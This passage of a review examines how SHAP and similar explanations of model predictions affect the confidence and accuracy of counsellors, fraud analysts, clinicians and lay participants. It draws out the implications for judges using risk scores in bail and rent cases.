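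At three centres, the screen showed counsellors the prediction and six features taken from a SHAP explanation, while at the other three it showed only the prediction. For a high-risk prediction, the list contained the six features that had raised the predicted risk most, and for a low-risk prediction, the six that had lowered it most. Only medium-risk predictions came with both kinds of feature. A full SHAP chart would give a judge a more balanced picture, because it also shows the features that moved the prediction the other way.

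Wan and colleagues expected counsellors to be more confident when the SHAP list matched their existing beliefs about unemployment. They inferred these beliefs, rather than asking about them, by finding the features that best accounted for counsellors' final assessments. There were seven, including age, receipt of a social integration subsidy and an earlier spell of long-term unemployment. The *overlap* in a case is the number of these seven features among the six that SHAP picked out. The researchers could calculate it for every case, including those where the counsellor never saw the SHAP list.

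This method measures beliefs indirectly. The counsellors saw the model's assessment before making their own, so the seven features may partly reflect what drives the model. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this but assume the result is close to the counsellors' own judgement.

### The effect of overlap, step by step

Comparing average confidence at the two groups of centres would not isolate the effect of SHAP, because counsellors at some centres may simply be more self-assured. Comparing cases with high and low overlap within the SHAP centres would not isolate it either, because some kinds of case are easier to assess. Wan and colleagues therefore used a method called *difference-in-differences*, which combines the two comparisons. These are the average confidence ratings implied by their regression:

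| Overlap | Without SHAP | With SHAP | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No features | 3.878 | 3.628 | −0.250 |
| Four or more features | 3.734 | 3.768 | +0.034 |
| Difference | −0.144 | +0.140 | 0.284 |

At the centres without SHAP, counsellors were 0.144 points less confident in cases with high overlap than in cases with none. At the SHAP centres, counsellors were 0.140 points more confident in the cases with high overlap. The difference between −0.144 and 0.140 is 0.284 points, which is the effect of overlap when counsellors can see it, provided that the gap between the two kinds of case would otherwise have been the same at both groups of centres.

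The 0.284-point gain is relative, and most of it comes from a fall in confidence. When SHAP listed none of the seven features, counsellors who saw the list were 0.25 points less confident than counsellors who did not. When it listed four or more, they were 0.034 points more confident. The sizes of the fall and the rise are less certain than their total. If counsellors at the SHAP centres were 0.1 points less confident than the others even without SHAP, then seeing the list lowered confidence by 0.15 points in the first case and raised it by 0.13 in the second.

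Cases with no overlap also seem to have been rare, perhaps 3–5% of the cases with two or fewer overlapping features, judging by the standard errors. When Wan and colleagues compared four or more overlaps with two or fewer, the relative gain shrank to 0.028 points. In the cases with two or fewer overlaps, average confidence with and without SHAP differed by only 0.006 points. A before-and-after survey of these counsellors might have shown no change and missed the fall in the cases with no overlap.

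SHAP could also make counsellors more confident in overriding the model. Wan and colleagues identified features that tended to make counsellors raise the risk above the model's assessment, such as having no personal employment plan or not being an EU citizen. When counsellors did raise the risk, they were about 0.18 points more confident with SHAP than without it if the SHAP list included at least two of these features, and 0.09 points less confident if it included none. Similarly, a judge who thinks a 40% rent cut is too small might feel surer about ordering 50% after seeing "loss of income" at the top of the chart. The role of citizenship is more worrying, because a chart that lists a defendant's nationality could strengthen a judge's belief that foreigners are a greater risk.

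### Six centres or thousands of cases

Wan and colleagues checked whether the 0.284 could be due to chance by repeatedly shuffling the individual observations and recalculating the figure. Only 1% of the shuffles gave a result above 0.093, so the 0.284 looks very unlikely to be due to chance.

This test probably overstates the certainty because it treats each case as separate evidence. The researchers assigned SHAP to whole centres, and cases from the same centre share its counsellors, local job market and habits. A test that followed the design would reshuffle which of the six centres got SHAP. There are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so even the most extreme result could not have a p-value below 5%.

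Wan and colleagues reply that differences between centres are very unlikely to explain the result, because the relative gain grows with the difference in overlap. It was 0.028 when they compared the high-overlap cases with those that had at most two overlaps, 0.078 with at most one, and 0.284 with none. This pattern counts in favour of their explanation, but the three comparisons are not independent, because they use the same high-overlap cases and each set of low-overlap cases contains the next. Counsellors at the SHAP centres might also have already been less comfortable with unusual cases, which would produce the same pattern.

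The two groups of counsellors were similar in age, education, gender and length of service, but differed in how many candidates they saw per month. The smallest result, 0.028, is also fragile because it was significant at the 5% level in the shuffling test but only at the 10% level in the regression.

### Whether overlap is good evidence

Wan and colleagues call the relative gain in confidence unwarranted and say such agreement could create an "illusion of understanding" in bail hearings. In their example, two job candidates have equally good predicted performance, but the explanation attributes one prediction to a PhD and the other to an online course certificate. An employer who values PhDs will feel more confident about the first candidate and hire them.

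The example is persuasive because it assumes the two predictions are equally good. In practice, a match with an experienced person's beliefs could indicate that the prediction is right. The extra confidence is justified if predictions with high overlap are right more often than others. The 2022 paper does not compare overlap with what later happened to the candidates.

Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, returned to the experiment with data on who had actually become long-term unemployed. They studied 5,728 high-risk predictions, focusing on one feature, college education. The model tended to associate it with a higher risk of long-term unemployment, while counsellors seemed to believe the opposite, since they often lowered the assessed risk for graduates.

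Final assessments were less accurate with SHAP than without it, by 3.5 percentage points when the SHAP list did not include college education and by 13.9 points when it did. Wan and colleagues suggest that the list drew counsellors' attention to the one feature they disagreed with and away from other relevant facts.

The regressions also allow a comparison of confidence and accuracy, depending on what the counsellor did with the prediction:

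| Counsellor's decision | College education in the SHAP list? | Effect of SHAP on confidence | Effect of SHAP on accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kept the high-risk prediction | No | −0.01 | −2 points |
| Kept the high-risk prediction | Yes | +0.17 | −7 points |
| Lowered the risk | No | +0.10 | +2 points |
| Lowered the risk | Yes | −0.06 | −19 points |

Counsellors who lowered a graduate's predicted risk after seeing the SHAP list were much less accurate than those who lowered it without SHAP, but they felt only slightly less confident. Counsellors who kept the prediction felt more confident, although their accuracy did not improve.

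This last result is hard to explain by the overlap mechanism, under which counsellors should be less confident when SHAP highlights a feature that contradicts their beliefs. Wan and colleagues suggest that the explanation reduced confusion among those who kept the prediction. But counsellors chose whether to keep it after seeing the SHAP list, so those who kept it with SHAP may differ from those who kept it without. Perhaps only counsellors who were already sure kept a prediction whose explanation they disliked. The follow-up also uses the same six centres, so it is not an independent replication.

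The overlap mechanism would fit the Italian survey well, since judges would expect most of the three listed features to matter. If the list had included the registry where the tenant filed the case, their confidence might have fallen even with the same proposed rent cut.

### Early experiments with fraud analysts

Online shops employ analysts to review card payments that a model scores as suspicious but not suspicious enough to block. An analyst sees details such as the billing address and the card's history and decides whether to let the payment through. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in which three professional analysts decided correctly 62.0% of the time with these details alone, 51.0% when they also saw the model's score, and 59.7% when they saw the score with SHAP. SHAP seemed to recover most of the accuracy lost when analysts saw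 the score, but the difference between the score alone and the score with SHAP was not statistically significant.

The trial was also unrealistic because half the payments were fraudulent. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports a repeat of the trial with the same three analysts, the real fraud rate of 15%, and only payments that each analyst had not seen before. Analysts could now pass a payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. After each decision, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 5 as sure.

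| What the analysts saw | Sure of the decision | Correct decisions | Average time | Passed to a senior colleague |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment details | 12% | 76.6% | 79 seconds | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 24% | 82.2% | 51 seconds | 2.2% |
| Details, score and SHAP | 27% | 81.9% | 67 seconds | 3.2% |

The score alone doubled how often analysts felt sure, and adding SHAP raised this by only three percentage points, which could be due to chance. If a study introduced the prediction and the SHAP chart together, researchers might credit SHAP with reassurance that came mostly from the prediction. Amarasinghe and colleagues make a similar criticism of an early medical study of SHAP, in which five anaesthetists worked with either an explained prediction or no prediction.

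Two other explanation methods did raise confidence significantly, to 33% and 36%. However, analysts saw the three types of screen in the order shown in the table, so some of the increases may reflect growing familiarity with the task. SHAP was also the first explanation they saw, so it is hard to compare with the other methods.

The experiment also included two placebo explanations, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address. With these, the analysts' confidence fell back to about what it was when they saw only the score. Growing familiarity can't explain that drop, because the analysts saw the placebos last. They evidently noticed that the explanations were poor, so just seeing a chart was not enough to reassure them. But they did not pass more payments to a senior colleague, and their decisions were about as accurate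 as with real explanations.

How often analysts pass a payment on is a useful behavioural measure of doubt. Analysts reported more confidence with real explanations than with the score alone, but they did not pass on significantly fewer payments. For judges, a comparable measure might be how often they adjourn a hearing or ask for more evidence.

### Eight versions of SHAP

The largest fraud experiment, by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, had 37 participants and 3,735 case reviews. Only five participants were professional fraud analysts, although many of the others knew a lot about machine learning. The cases came from five datasets. One contained real card payments, and the others covered pregnancy risks, income and two kinds of credit. Participants saw the model's score with either no explanation or a bar chart of the four features that contributed most to it, based on one of eight variants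 of Shapley values. The variants differ in how the software fills in unknown facts.

Participants rated their confidence in each decision as weak, moderate or strong, and the paper reports the effects on these ratings as *odds ratios*. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. Suppose people without an explanation report strong confidence in 40% of cases, so the odds are 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67. An odds ratio of 1.58 would raise the odds by 58% to about 1.05, which corresponds to strong confidence in 51% of cases, an increase of 11 percentage points. An odds ratio of 1 means no change.

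| How the software fills in unknown facts | Odds ratio for higher confidence | Odds ratio for a correct decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From past cases that match the known facts | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| From altered versions of the case with a different output | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| With each feature's average | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| From past cases whose outputs fall in a chosen range | 1.30 | 0.79 |
| With zeros | 1.20 | 1.04 |
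| From past cases, separately for each fact | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| From past cases at random | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| With any value in the feature's range | 1.02 | 0.84 |

The three largest increases in confidence are too big to be explained by having tested eight variants, but the smallest could easily be noise. Whether SHAP noticeably raises judges' confidence could therefore depend on whether a court chooses matching or random past cases, a technical setting that no judge would see.

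No variant reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit or harm. For the variant with matching cases, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy odds ratio runs from about 0.68 to 1.44. If people made 75% of decisions correctly without explanations, this range would correspond to between 67% and 81% with them.

It is also unclear why some variants raised confidence more than others. Clarity does not explain the difference, since participants were especially likely to call the charts confusing when the software filled in zeros or used cases with outputs in a chosen range, but the estimates for confidence were above 1 for those variants too. Confidence was lower when charts concentrated the credit on a few features, which casts doubt on the idea that short, simple explanations are the most reassuring.

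One possible reason is that several bars of moderate length look like separate reasons. In the rent case, a chart that splits the credit between loss of income and fall in turnover might persuade a judge more than a chart with one long bar, even though those two features reflect the same hardship. This can't be the only reason, because the variant that used any value in a feature's range also spread the credit widely but hardly affected confidence.

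Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that explanations create a serious risk of automation bias, because confidence rose and accuracy did not. The risk is real, but their reported results don't show that automation bias occurred. They don't report how often participants followed wrong predictions with and without a chart, and a three-step confidence rating can't show whether people were overconfident. Participants were less confident overall when the model was uncertain or its score was further from the truth, so they had some sense of which cases were difficult. The paper does not report whether the charts made them better or worse at recognising those cases.

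Five of the seven authors are affiliated with Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, and Feedzai employees also took part in the two earlier studies. The company would presumably prefer to find that explanations help analysts, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain the disappointing accuracy results. But the three studies share some researchers and much of their set-up, so they are less independent than studies from unconnected teams would be.

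### Doctors and explained predictions

Doctors resemble judges in their long training and personal responsibility, but many of the clinical studies measure opinions or test something other than SHAP. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) describes two British studies of general practitioners who received cancer risk predictions. In the first, by Kostopoulou and colleagues, the doctors' inclination to refer a patient changed 26% of the time, but they reversed their decision only 3% of the time. The changed decisions were more consistent with clinical guidelines. In the follow-up, Pálfi and colleagues added a chart of how much each feature counted, based on the model's own weights, but the chart did not increase the doctors' trust or their use of the predictions.

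*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 121 people who treat patients remotely diagnosed sore throats, first with a familiar checklist called the Centor score and then with an AI. One group saw bars for four signs, such as pus and enlarged tonsils, much like a SHAP chart, though the researchers had made up the values by hand. The other groups saw the AI's accuracy figures or similar cases. Overall, participants agreed with the AI more often than with the checklist but said they trusted it less, and they asked for more in-person tests to confirm a diagnosis.

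The AI was always right, so the experiment could not detect overreliance. No group saw the AI's prediction without supporting information, so it is also unclear whether the bars themselves had any effect. Still, the result suggests a risk that when courts introduce a new model alongside an established instrument, judges will follow the new model more while telling researchers that they prefer the old one.

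Interviews give some support to the overlap mechanism. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff said they liked SHAP charts, and many felt the charts matched their clinical experience. One said that the top feature "matches what I would have guessed at first glance". Another said they did not know what a SHAP value was, though a brief explanation cleared up the participants' initial confusion about labels and units.

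A SHAP chart that matches users' expectations is weaker evidence that a prediction is correct if developers chose the method because its charts looked right. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of intensive-care clinicians who received advice on treating sepsis, reports that its combination of model and SHAP gave more "clinically sensible explanations" than the alternatives. That is a natural reason to choose a method, but if developers select this way, users will see plausible charts whether or not the individual prediction is correct.

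Clinicians may prefer SHAP with a set of rules to SHAP alone. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), 14 health professionals in Bangladesh compared explanations of predicted pregnancy risks in three cases. They chose the combination 30 times out of 42 and SHAP alone 10 times. The preference for the combination was weakest in the high-risk case, where six of the 14 chose SHAP alone. These preferences don't show which explanation would have led to better decisions.

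The systematic review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* found three studies of explanations for models that use tabular data. All three linked explanations to greater trust, but results varied in two of them, and in one it was unclear how many clinicians took part or how the researchers measured trust.

### How far these professionals resemble judges

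Experienced professionals may react differently to predictions that come with explanations than the laypeople in most experiments do. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that dermatologists switched to the AI's correct advice in only 10% of cases where their first answer was wrong. In the hotel-review experiment described earlier, the figure was 30–39%. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but judges may change their answers as rarely as the dermatologists did. If so, a SHAP chart could often affect how judges feel about a decision without changing it.

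Judges also have firm beliefs that a SHAP chart can confirm or contradict. Their beliefs about which facts matter in a rent case rest partly on law, but their beliefs about who will be arrested again are about how people behave and may be wrong, like the counsellors' apparent belief about college graduates. The job-centre experiment is therefore a better guide to how judges would respond to SHAP in bail cases than in rent cases.

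Like judges, the counsellors also learned little from their mistakes. According to Wan and colleagues, they received no feedback on whether their assessments were accurate. Bail judges can get feedback only on the defendants they release, and a judge in a rent case may hear nothing more unless someone appeals. By contrast, card fraud is often discovered when the card's owner disputes the charge, and a throat culture can settle a diagnosis. People who get such feedback have a better chance of discovering that a reassuring chart accompanied a bad prediction.

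None of these experiments required participants to give written reasons, as a judge must. Counsellors chose a risk level and a confidence rating, and fraud analysts clicked a button. Having to write a judgment might make a judge notice that the SHAP chart does not justify the exact figure. Alternatively, the judge might copy the top features into the judgment and become more confident because the reasons look complete. An experiment could test this by asking half the participants to justify their decisions in writing.

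Time pressure also varies. Fraud analysts spent about a minute on each payment, and SHAP slowed them by 16 seconds in the later trial. A judge with a long list of bail hearings works under similar pressure, while a judge writing a ruling on rent can return to the file. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of clinical research, links overreliance to time pressure and to explanations that users found highly reassuring. Judges at busy bail hearings might therefore be more vulnerable to a persuasive chart than judges in rent cases.

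The counsellors, analysts and doctors also had nobody arguing against the prediction. In court, the landlord's lawyer could object that the model ignores three months' rent the landlord has already waived, and the tenant's lawyer could object to the chart's row about having no lawyer in earlier proceedings. Such objections might lower a judge's confidence in a bad prediction more than the chart had raised it, but only if the parties see the chart too.

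## Laboratory experiments on explained predictions of reoffending

The largest experiments on explained predictions of reoffending used laypeople, who read short profiles of real defendants and estimated the risk each one posed. The researchers knew what the defendants later did, so they could check whether people relied on the model more when it was accurate. Explanations seldom helped people do this, and adding them to a risk score made people's estimates little more accurate.

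### Pretrial and loan predictions in 2019

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked 1,156 online workers to estimate how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested before trial, and 732 to estimate how likely borrowers were to default on a loan. Each person estimated the risk in 40 real cases, to the nearest 10 percentage points, and earned a small bonus for accuracy. The pretrial model used five facts about each defendant, such as age and earlier failures to appear, and had an AUC of 0.66, about the same as the Public Safety Assessment (PSA).

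One group of participants saw only the profile, a second also saw the model's risk estimate, and a third saw the estimate with a list of the features that had notably raised or lowered it. The lists came from a method other than SHAP that also splits a prediction among its features. Three more groups tested possible remedies, discussed below.

Each answer scored 1 minus the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome. Someone who put a defendant's risk at 40% would score 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 if the defendant caused no trouble (an outcome of 0) and 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 if he missed court (an outcome of 1).

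In the pretrial cases, people who saw only the profiles scored 0.750 on average, people who also saw the model's estimate scored 0.774, and the model alone scored 0.803. Seeing the estimate therefore closed a little under half of the gap between unaided people and the model. Adding the explanation made no significant difference in either the pretrial or the loan cases.

At the end, participants rated how confident they had been in their decisions. The averages were 3.1 out of 5 for pretrial cases and 3.2 for loans. More confident people were not significantly more accurate, whether they saw explanations or only the estimate.

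Part of this may be noise. Judging by the reported effect sizes, chance typically moves a person's average over 40 cases by about 0.04, more than the 0.024 people gained from seeing the estimate. Green and Chen adjusted for the model's performance on the same cases, which should remove some of that noise but not all.

### When a risk estimate counts as wrong

Green and Chen also tested whether people relied more on the model in the cases where it scored better. For pretrial cases, people relied on it more where it scored worse, both with explanations and with only the estimate. For loans, people relied on it more where it scored better when they had explanations, but there was no significant relationship when they had only the estimate.

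This is a demanding test. Suppose the model gives each of ten defendants a 30% risk of missing court, and three of them miss it. The estimate was right for the group, but it scores only 0.51 for those three and 0.91 for the other seven. If nothing in the profiles distinguishes the three, no explanation could give a participant a reason to distrust the estimate for them in particular. Participants who don't rely less on low-scoring predictions are therefore not always relying too much on the model. A rent proposal based on a mistyped income is different, because a careful reader could find the error in the file.

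The explanations were also meant to stop people from double counting facts. The accuracy results show no sign that the explanations helped, though they don't measure double counting directly.

The explanations also did not remove racial differences in how people used the model. The model did not use race, but participants saw each defendant's race in the profile. On average, their estimates were higher than the model's for black defendants and lower for white defendants, and this difference was significant both with and without explanations.

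### The same task with SHAP

Ibrahim and colleagues repeated much of this design in 2023 with real SHAP values, using data on 6,159 defendants whom a court had scored with COMPAS. They trained their own model, which had an AUC of 0.68. Each of the 559 online participants rated 30 defendants from 0 to 10. Some saw the full SHAP lists, and others saw only the feature that raised the score most and the one that lowered it most. Two more groups saw counterfactual explanations, which could change any of the model's six features in the "diverse" version but only three in the "selective" version.

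The table shows how much of the gap between unaided people and the model each display closed:

| What participants saw with the profile | Share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- |
| Risk score only | 56% |
| Score and full SHAP lists | 54% |
| Score and top SHAP feature in each direction | 47% |
| Score and diverse counterfactuals | 45% |
| Score and selective counterfactuals | 38% |

None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over the bare score, though all of them beat having no model at all.

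Ibrahim and colleagues then looked only at defendants the model had misclassified as high-risk or low-risk. In these cases, diverse counterfactuals improved people's estimates compared with the score alone, but neither version of SHAP did. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that some explanations might disguise inaccurate predictions. However, these results show only that SHAP failed to expose errors, not that people with SHAP followed wrong scores more often.

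The full SHAP lists did better on one question. People's opinions of the model's fairness tracked the gap between its false alarm rates for black and white defendants only when they saw these lists. That would be useful to a judge, but one significant result out of five tests may be luck.

Some participants used the explanations sensibly. One wrote that they kept forgetting to consider age until they saw it in the explanation. A similar reminder might help a judge working through a long bail list, though a checklist could provide it just as well.

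Average confidence was between 3 and 4 out of 5 in every group, and confidence was unrelated to accuracy in every group. Since Ibrahim and colleagues give only this range, SHAP could have had a modest effect on confidence that the range doesn't show. Their experiment is better evidence on whether confidence was warranted than on whether SHAP raised it.

### Familiar tasks and existing beliefs

SHAP may work better when people know something about the subject. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) ran randomised experiments on two tasks: predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years and predicting the type of tree cover in a forest. People felt they knew more about reoffending. The experiments compared four kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals and feature contributions, the family SHAP belongs to.

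Wang and Yin tested whether each kind of explanation improved people's understanding of the model, helped them notice when it was uncertain, and led them to trust it more when it was right than when it was wrong. On the forest task, many of the explanations did none of these things. On the reoffending task, feature contributions met more of the three criteria than the other explanations, while counterfactuals did not seem to help people match their trust to the model's correctness.

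This result is among the more favourable for SHAP-like charts. It partly conflicts with the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, where counterfactuals did better on wrong predictions, though the two teams used different displays and measures. It is also unclear how closely what judges and laypeople feel they know about crime matches what they actually know.

Explanations can also help people see that a whole model is unfair. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment on this by Dodge and colleagues. When the model was unfair, explanations of single predictions alarmed people more than general descriptions of the model did, because the explanations pointed to the unfair features. These explanations help a court choose between models, but they do not tell a judge which of a fair model's predictions to doubt.

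A chart may also change what people believe about later cases. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021) had people play an investment game in which they decided whether to lend money to borrowers who might not repay it. Some saw predictions with bar charts from LIME, which scores each feature much as SHAP does, and others saw only the predictions. The researchers measured beliefs before and after about which borrower characteristics mattered.

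People who saw the charts changed how they weighed the borrowers' characteristics, but their beliefs shifted unevenly. Bauer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits existing beliefs and discount the rest. Similarly, counsellors in the job-centre experiment were less confident when SHAP listed none of the features they seemed to believe in. A judge who sees "young age" at the top of many charts might also come to see young defendants as more dangerous, even in cases where no model is used.

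### A chart compared with a stated probability

A simpler way to tell a judge how much to trust a prediction is to show the model's probability of being right. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2020 on a task unrelated to crime, predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the main experiment, 72 people made their own prediction in each of 40 cases, then decided whether to use the model's. Half saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

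When the model's confidence was high, people who were shown it switched to the model's prediction more often than people who were not. Those who did not see it switched at about the same rate whether it was very high or close to chance.

The researchers then gave nine new participants a chart of Shapley values instead. They had hoped that the chart would show when the model's certainty was low, because no feature would stand out. But these participants' switching did not vary with the model's certainty, much like that of people who saw neither the chart nor the number.

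A sample of nine people is too small to rule out a moderate benefit from the charts, and the researchers recruited them separately, so they may have differed from the earlier participants. Still, the difference between the chart and the stated probability was statistically significant even in groups of nine.

There is also reason to expect the chart to do badly. A prediction can be uncertain because all the bars are short, or because long bars in opposite directions cancel out. A defendant with many convictions and a long record of appearing in court might get a 50% prediction and a chart full of long, persuasive bars.

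Showing the probability did not make final decisions more accurate. People were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the model, and they tended to be less accurate on the same cases as the model. When they saw that a prediction was uncertain, they therefore had nothing better to rely on. A judge who has heard the lawyers may do better, since some of what the lawyers say will be missing from the model's inputs.

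A reoffending risk score is a probability or can be converted into one. A model with an AUC around 0.66 will rarely give a particular defendant a probability of rearrest close to 1, and a plain statement such as "about four in ten people like this are arrested again" makes this uncertainty easier to see than a chart does.

### SHAP rewritten as prose

Because people often struggle with SHAP charts, several teams now use language models to turn the values into sentences, such as "The proposed reduction is high mainly because the tenant lost most of their income." In 2026, Lukassen and colleagues ran five experiments on such text, including the placebo test described earlier. All five used language models as readers.

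In one experiment, the readers judged how large the error in an electricity forecast was likely to be. They were right 41.7% of the time with SHAP values and figures on the model's past accuracy, and 39.2% when they also had the prose, a difference easily explained by chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.92 out of 5, which was not significant either. Adding the SHAP values and accuracy figures to the bare forecast raised confidence much more, from 3.33 to 3.81. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the prose inflates confidence, but their evidence for this is weak apart from the placebo test.

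Their evidence that prose can hide errors is stronger. They corrupted some inputs by making recent electricity use too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones. The forecasting model then produced bad forecasts, SHAP explained them faithfully, and the prose made them sound reasonable. This is much like the case of the clerk who types an income loss of 80% instead of 8%.

| Type of forecast | Called reliable without prose | Called reliable with prose |
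| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal inputs | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Corrupted inputs | 70.0% | 85.0% |

The prose made readers more willing to call any forecast reliable, especially one with corrupted inputs. If half of all forecasts had corrupted inputs, readers who called a forecast reliable would be right 58% of the time without the prose and 54% with it.

Human readers might notice a strange number more often than these language models did, or they might be more easily swayed by fluent text. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shymanski and colleagues, in which users found placebo explanations as satisfying as useful ones, and a 2026 paper by Fan and colleagues on how persuasive explanations can sustain people's trust in wrong outputs. Prose explanations pose a further risk in court because they look like a judge's reasons and are easier to paste into a ruling than a bar chart.

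### Pooled results

Individual experiments disagree, so researchers have combined them in meta-analyses. In an early one, Schemmer, Hemmer, Nitsche, Kühl and Vössing (2022) found that people did better with explained AI predictions than without AI, but found no effect of adding explanations to the predictions. Ibrahim and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiment.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Whether the AI came with an explanation made no significant difference to this.

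These averages combine studies of medical images, fake reviews, loans and other tasks, so a particular chart could still help a particular kind of user. They also measure performance rather than confidence, and in the 2026 fraud-review experiment, SHAP raised confidence without reliably improving performance.

### Deciding before seeing the prediction

A change of procedure might prevent overreliance if explanations don't. People in one of Green and Chen's groups had to make their own estimate before they saw the model's, and could then revise their own. Their final scores averaged 0.782 for pretrial cases and 0.813 for loans, the best of any group in both settings. People who saw the model's estimate immediately averaged 0.774 and 0.802.

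The racial difference was also smaller among people who made their own decision before seeing the estimate. How far they departed from the estimate differed by 0.6 percentage points between black and white defendants, compared with 2.3 points among people who saw the estimate immediately.

Part of the improvement came from practice. Even the first estimates in this group were better than those of people who never saw the model (0.772 compared with 0.750 for pretrial cases), apparently because participants had learned what to look for from the model's answers in earlier cases. A judge who has used the same instrument for years may learn little more from it.

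Deciding first takes longer, since the judge has to decide everything twice. People who decided first also judged the model's accuracy poorly, and those who had seen it perform better rated it as less accurate. The effect on overreliance is disputed, because Spillner and colleagues found in 2026 that deciding first increased it. A court that adopted the procedure would need to test it with its own judges.

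Telling people the outcome after each case worked badly. Green and Chen's participants scored 0.751 with this feedback, hardly better than people without the model. After the first case, many began to answer 0% or 100%, as if they should have known what would happen. They matched the model's estimate 42.9% of the time in the first case, but only 26.4% of the time on average afterwards. Showing judges the results of many cases together might avoid this by making it clear that a 30% risk means the outcome happens in about three in ten cases.

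### Warnings and the decision itself

Courts have mostly relied on warnings. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required COMPAS scores to carry a notice about the tool's limits and told courts to exercise discretion. Green and Chen object that this assumes courts can tell good predictions from bad ones, which their participants could not do.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the Wisconsin warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They showed 50 past cases to 878 American laypeople with jury experience. The warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence but not their bail decisions, and did not help them identify the defendants who later reoffended. Putting the warnings in plainer language made little difference.

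A stronger version, which combined striking graphical warnings with feedback and payment for accuracy, did make participants follow the advice less. But they mainly stopped following it where it was closer to the truth, so the warnings replaced some overreliance with underreliance.

A prediction can also change how much weight people give to risk when they make a decision. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, studied 2,140 laypeople who made decisions as well as estimates. In the pretrial setting, a risk assessment made them more sensitive to increases in the risk they perceived. In a government loan setting, it made them more cautious and reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. A bail judge must also weigh the defendant's liberty, job and family, and a chart that shows only risk factors could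 lead the judge to give these even less weight.

### Public trust in explained rulings

Research on public trust instead measures whether people accept a ruling made about them. In November 2026, University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin announced a study of 859 UK adults, summarised in ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. Participants imagined that a court had ruled against them with help from AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and some got no explanation.

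| Average rating out of 7 | No explanation | With explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

Feeling respected accounted for 61–72% of the link between explanations and trust, according to the researchers. That makes sense for litigants, who want the court to take them seriously, but judges do not need a SHAP chart to feel respected.

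The ratings don't show that the extra trust was deserved. Fewer appeals would save everyone time and money if the ruling was right. But if the AI had used a false income figure and the explanation led the tenant not to appeal, the mistake would stand, and the judge would lose one of the few chances to learn that the prediction was wrong. The comparison with unexplained rulings may also exaggerate the benefit, since courts normally give some reasons and most people would think a ruling without any was unfair.

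Earlier research found weaker or more conditional effects. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek et al., 2018) gave participants descriptions of automated decisions that went against the person concerned, on matters such as loans, promotions and insurance. One of the explanation styles listed how much each input had counted, as SHAP does. The style affected how just a decision seemed mainly when participants could compare several styles. When they saw only one, the circumstances of the case had more influence.

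Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than proceedings before a human one. Giving the parties a hearing and making the AI's decisions easier to interpret reduced the gap. A court might therefore have good reason to publish explanations for litigants even if the explanations don't help the judge.

### From laypeople to judges

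Judges could respond differently from the online participants. Green and Chen's pretrial participants rated their familiarity with criminal justice at 2.8 out of 5, and they saw only the facts the model used plus race and gender. A judge also reads the case file, hears from the lawyers and often sees the defendant in person. This extra information gives the judge more ways to catch a bad prediction, but also more material to justify it.

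The incentives also differ. Participants earned more for accurate estimates, so it made sense for them to follow a model that was usually more accurate than they were. Judges earn nothing for matching the model. A judge who releases someone against a high score may face public blame if that person commits a crime, but hardly anyone will notice if the judge wrongly detains someone. Judges might therefore follow high scores more than low ones, whatever the chart shows.

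Experience could strengthen or weaken the effect of SHAP explanations on judges' confidence. Judges who have seen thousands of defendants may hold firmly to their first view, like the dermatologists who seldom switched to correct advice. They may also be more confident to begin with, which would make SHAP less likely to raise their confidence and more likely to confirm what they already think. Legal training does not guarantee scepticism, since Lakkaraju and Bastani found that misleading explanations can increase trust in a model among people trained in law.

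The results from lay participants are most likely to apply to judges where they depend on the explanation rather than the reader. A judge is no better able than an online worker to spot an error from a list of features that contains no sign of it. How much a judge's confidence would change, and whether the ruling would change too, depends much more on the judge and the courtroom.

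## What court records and trials show about judges' use of risk scores

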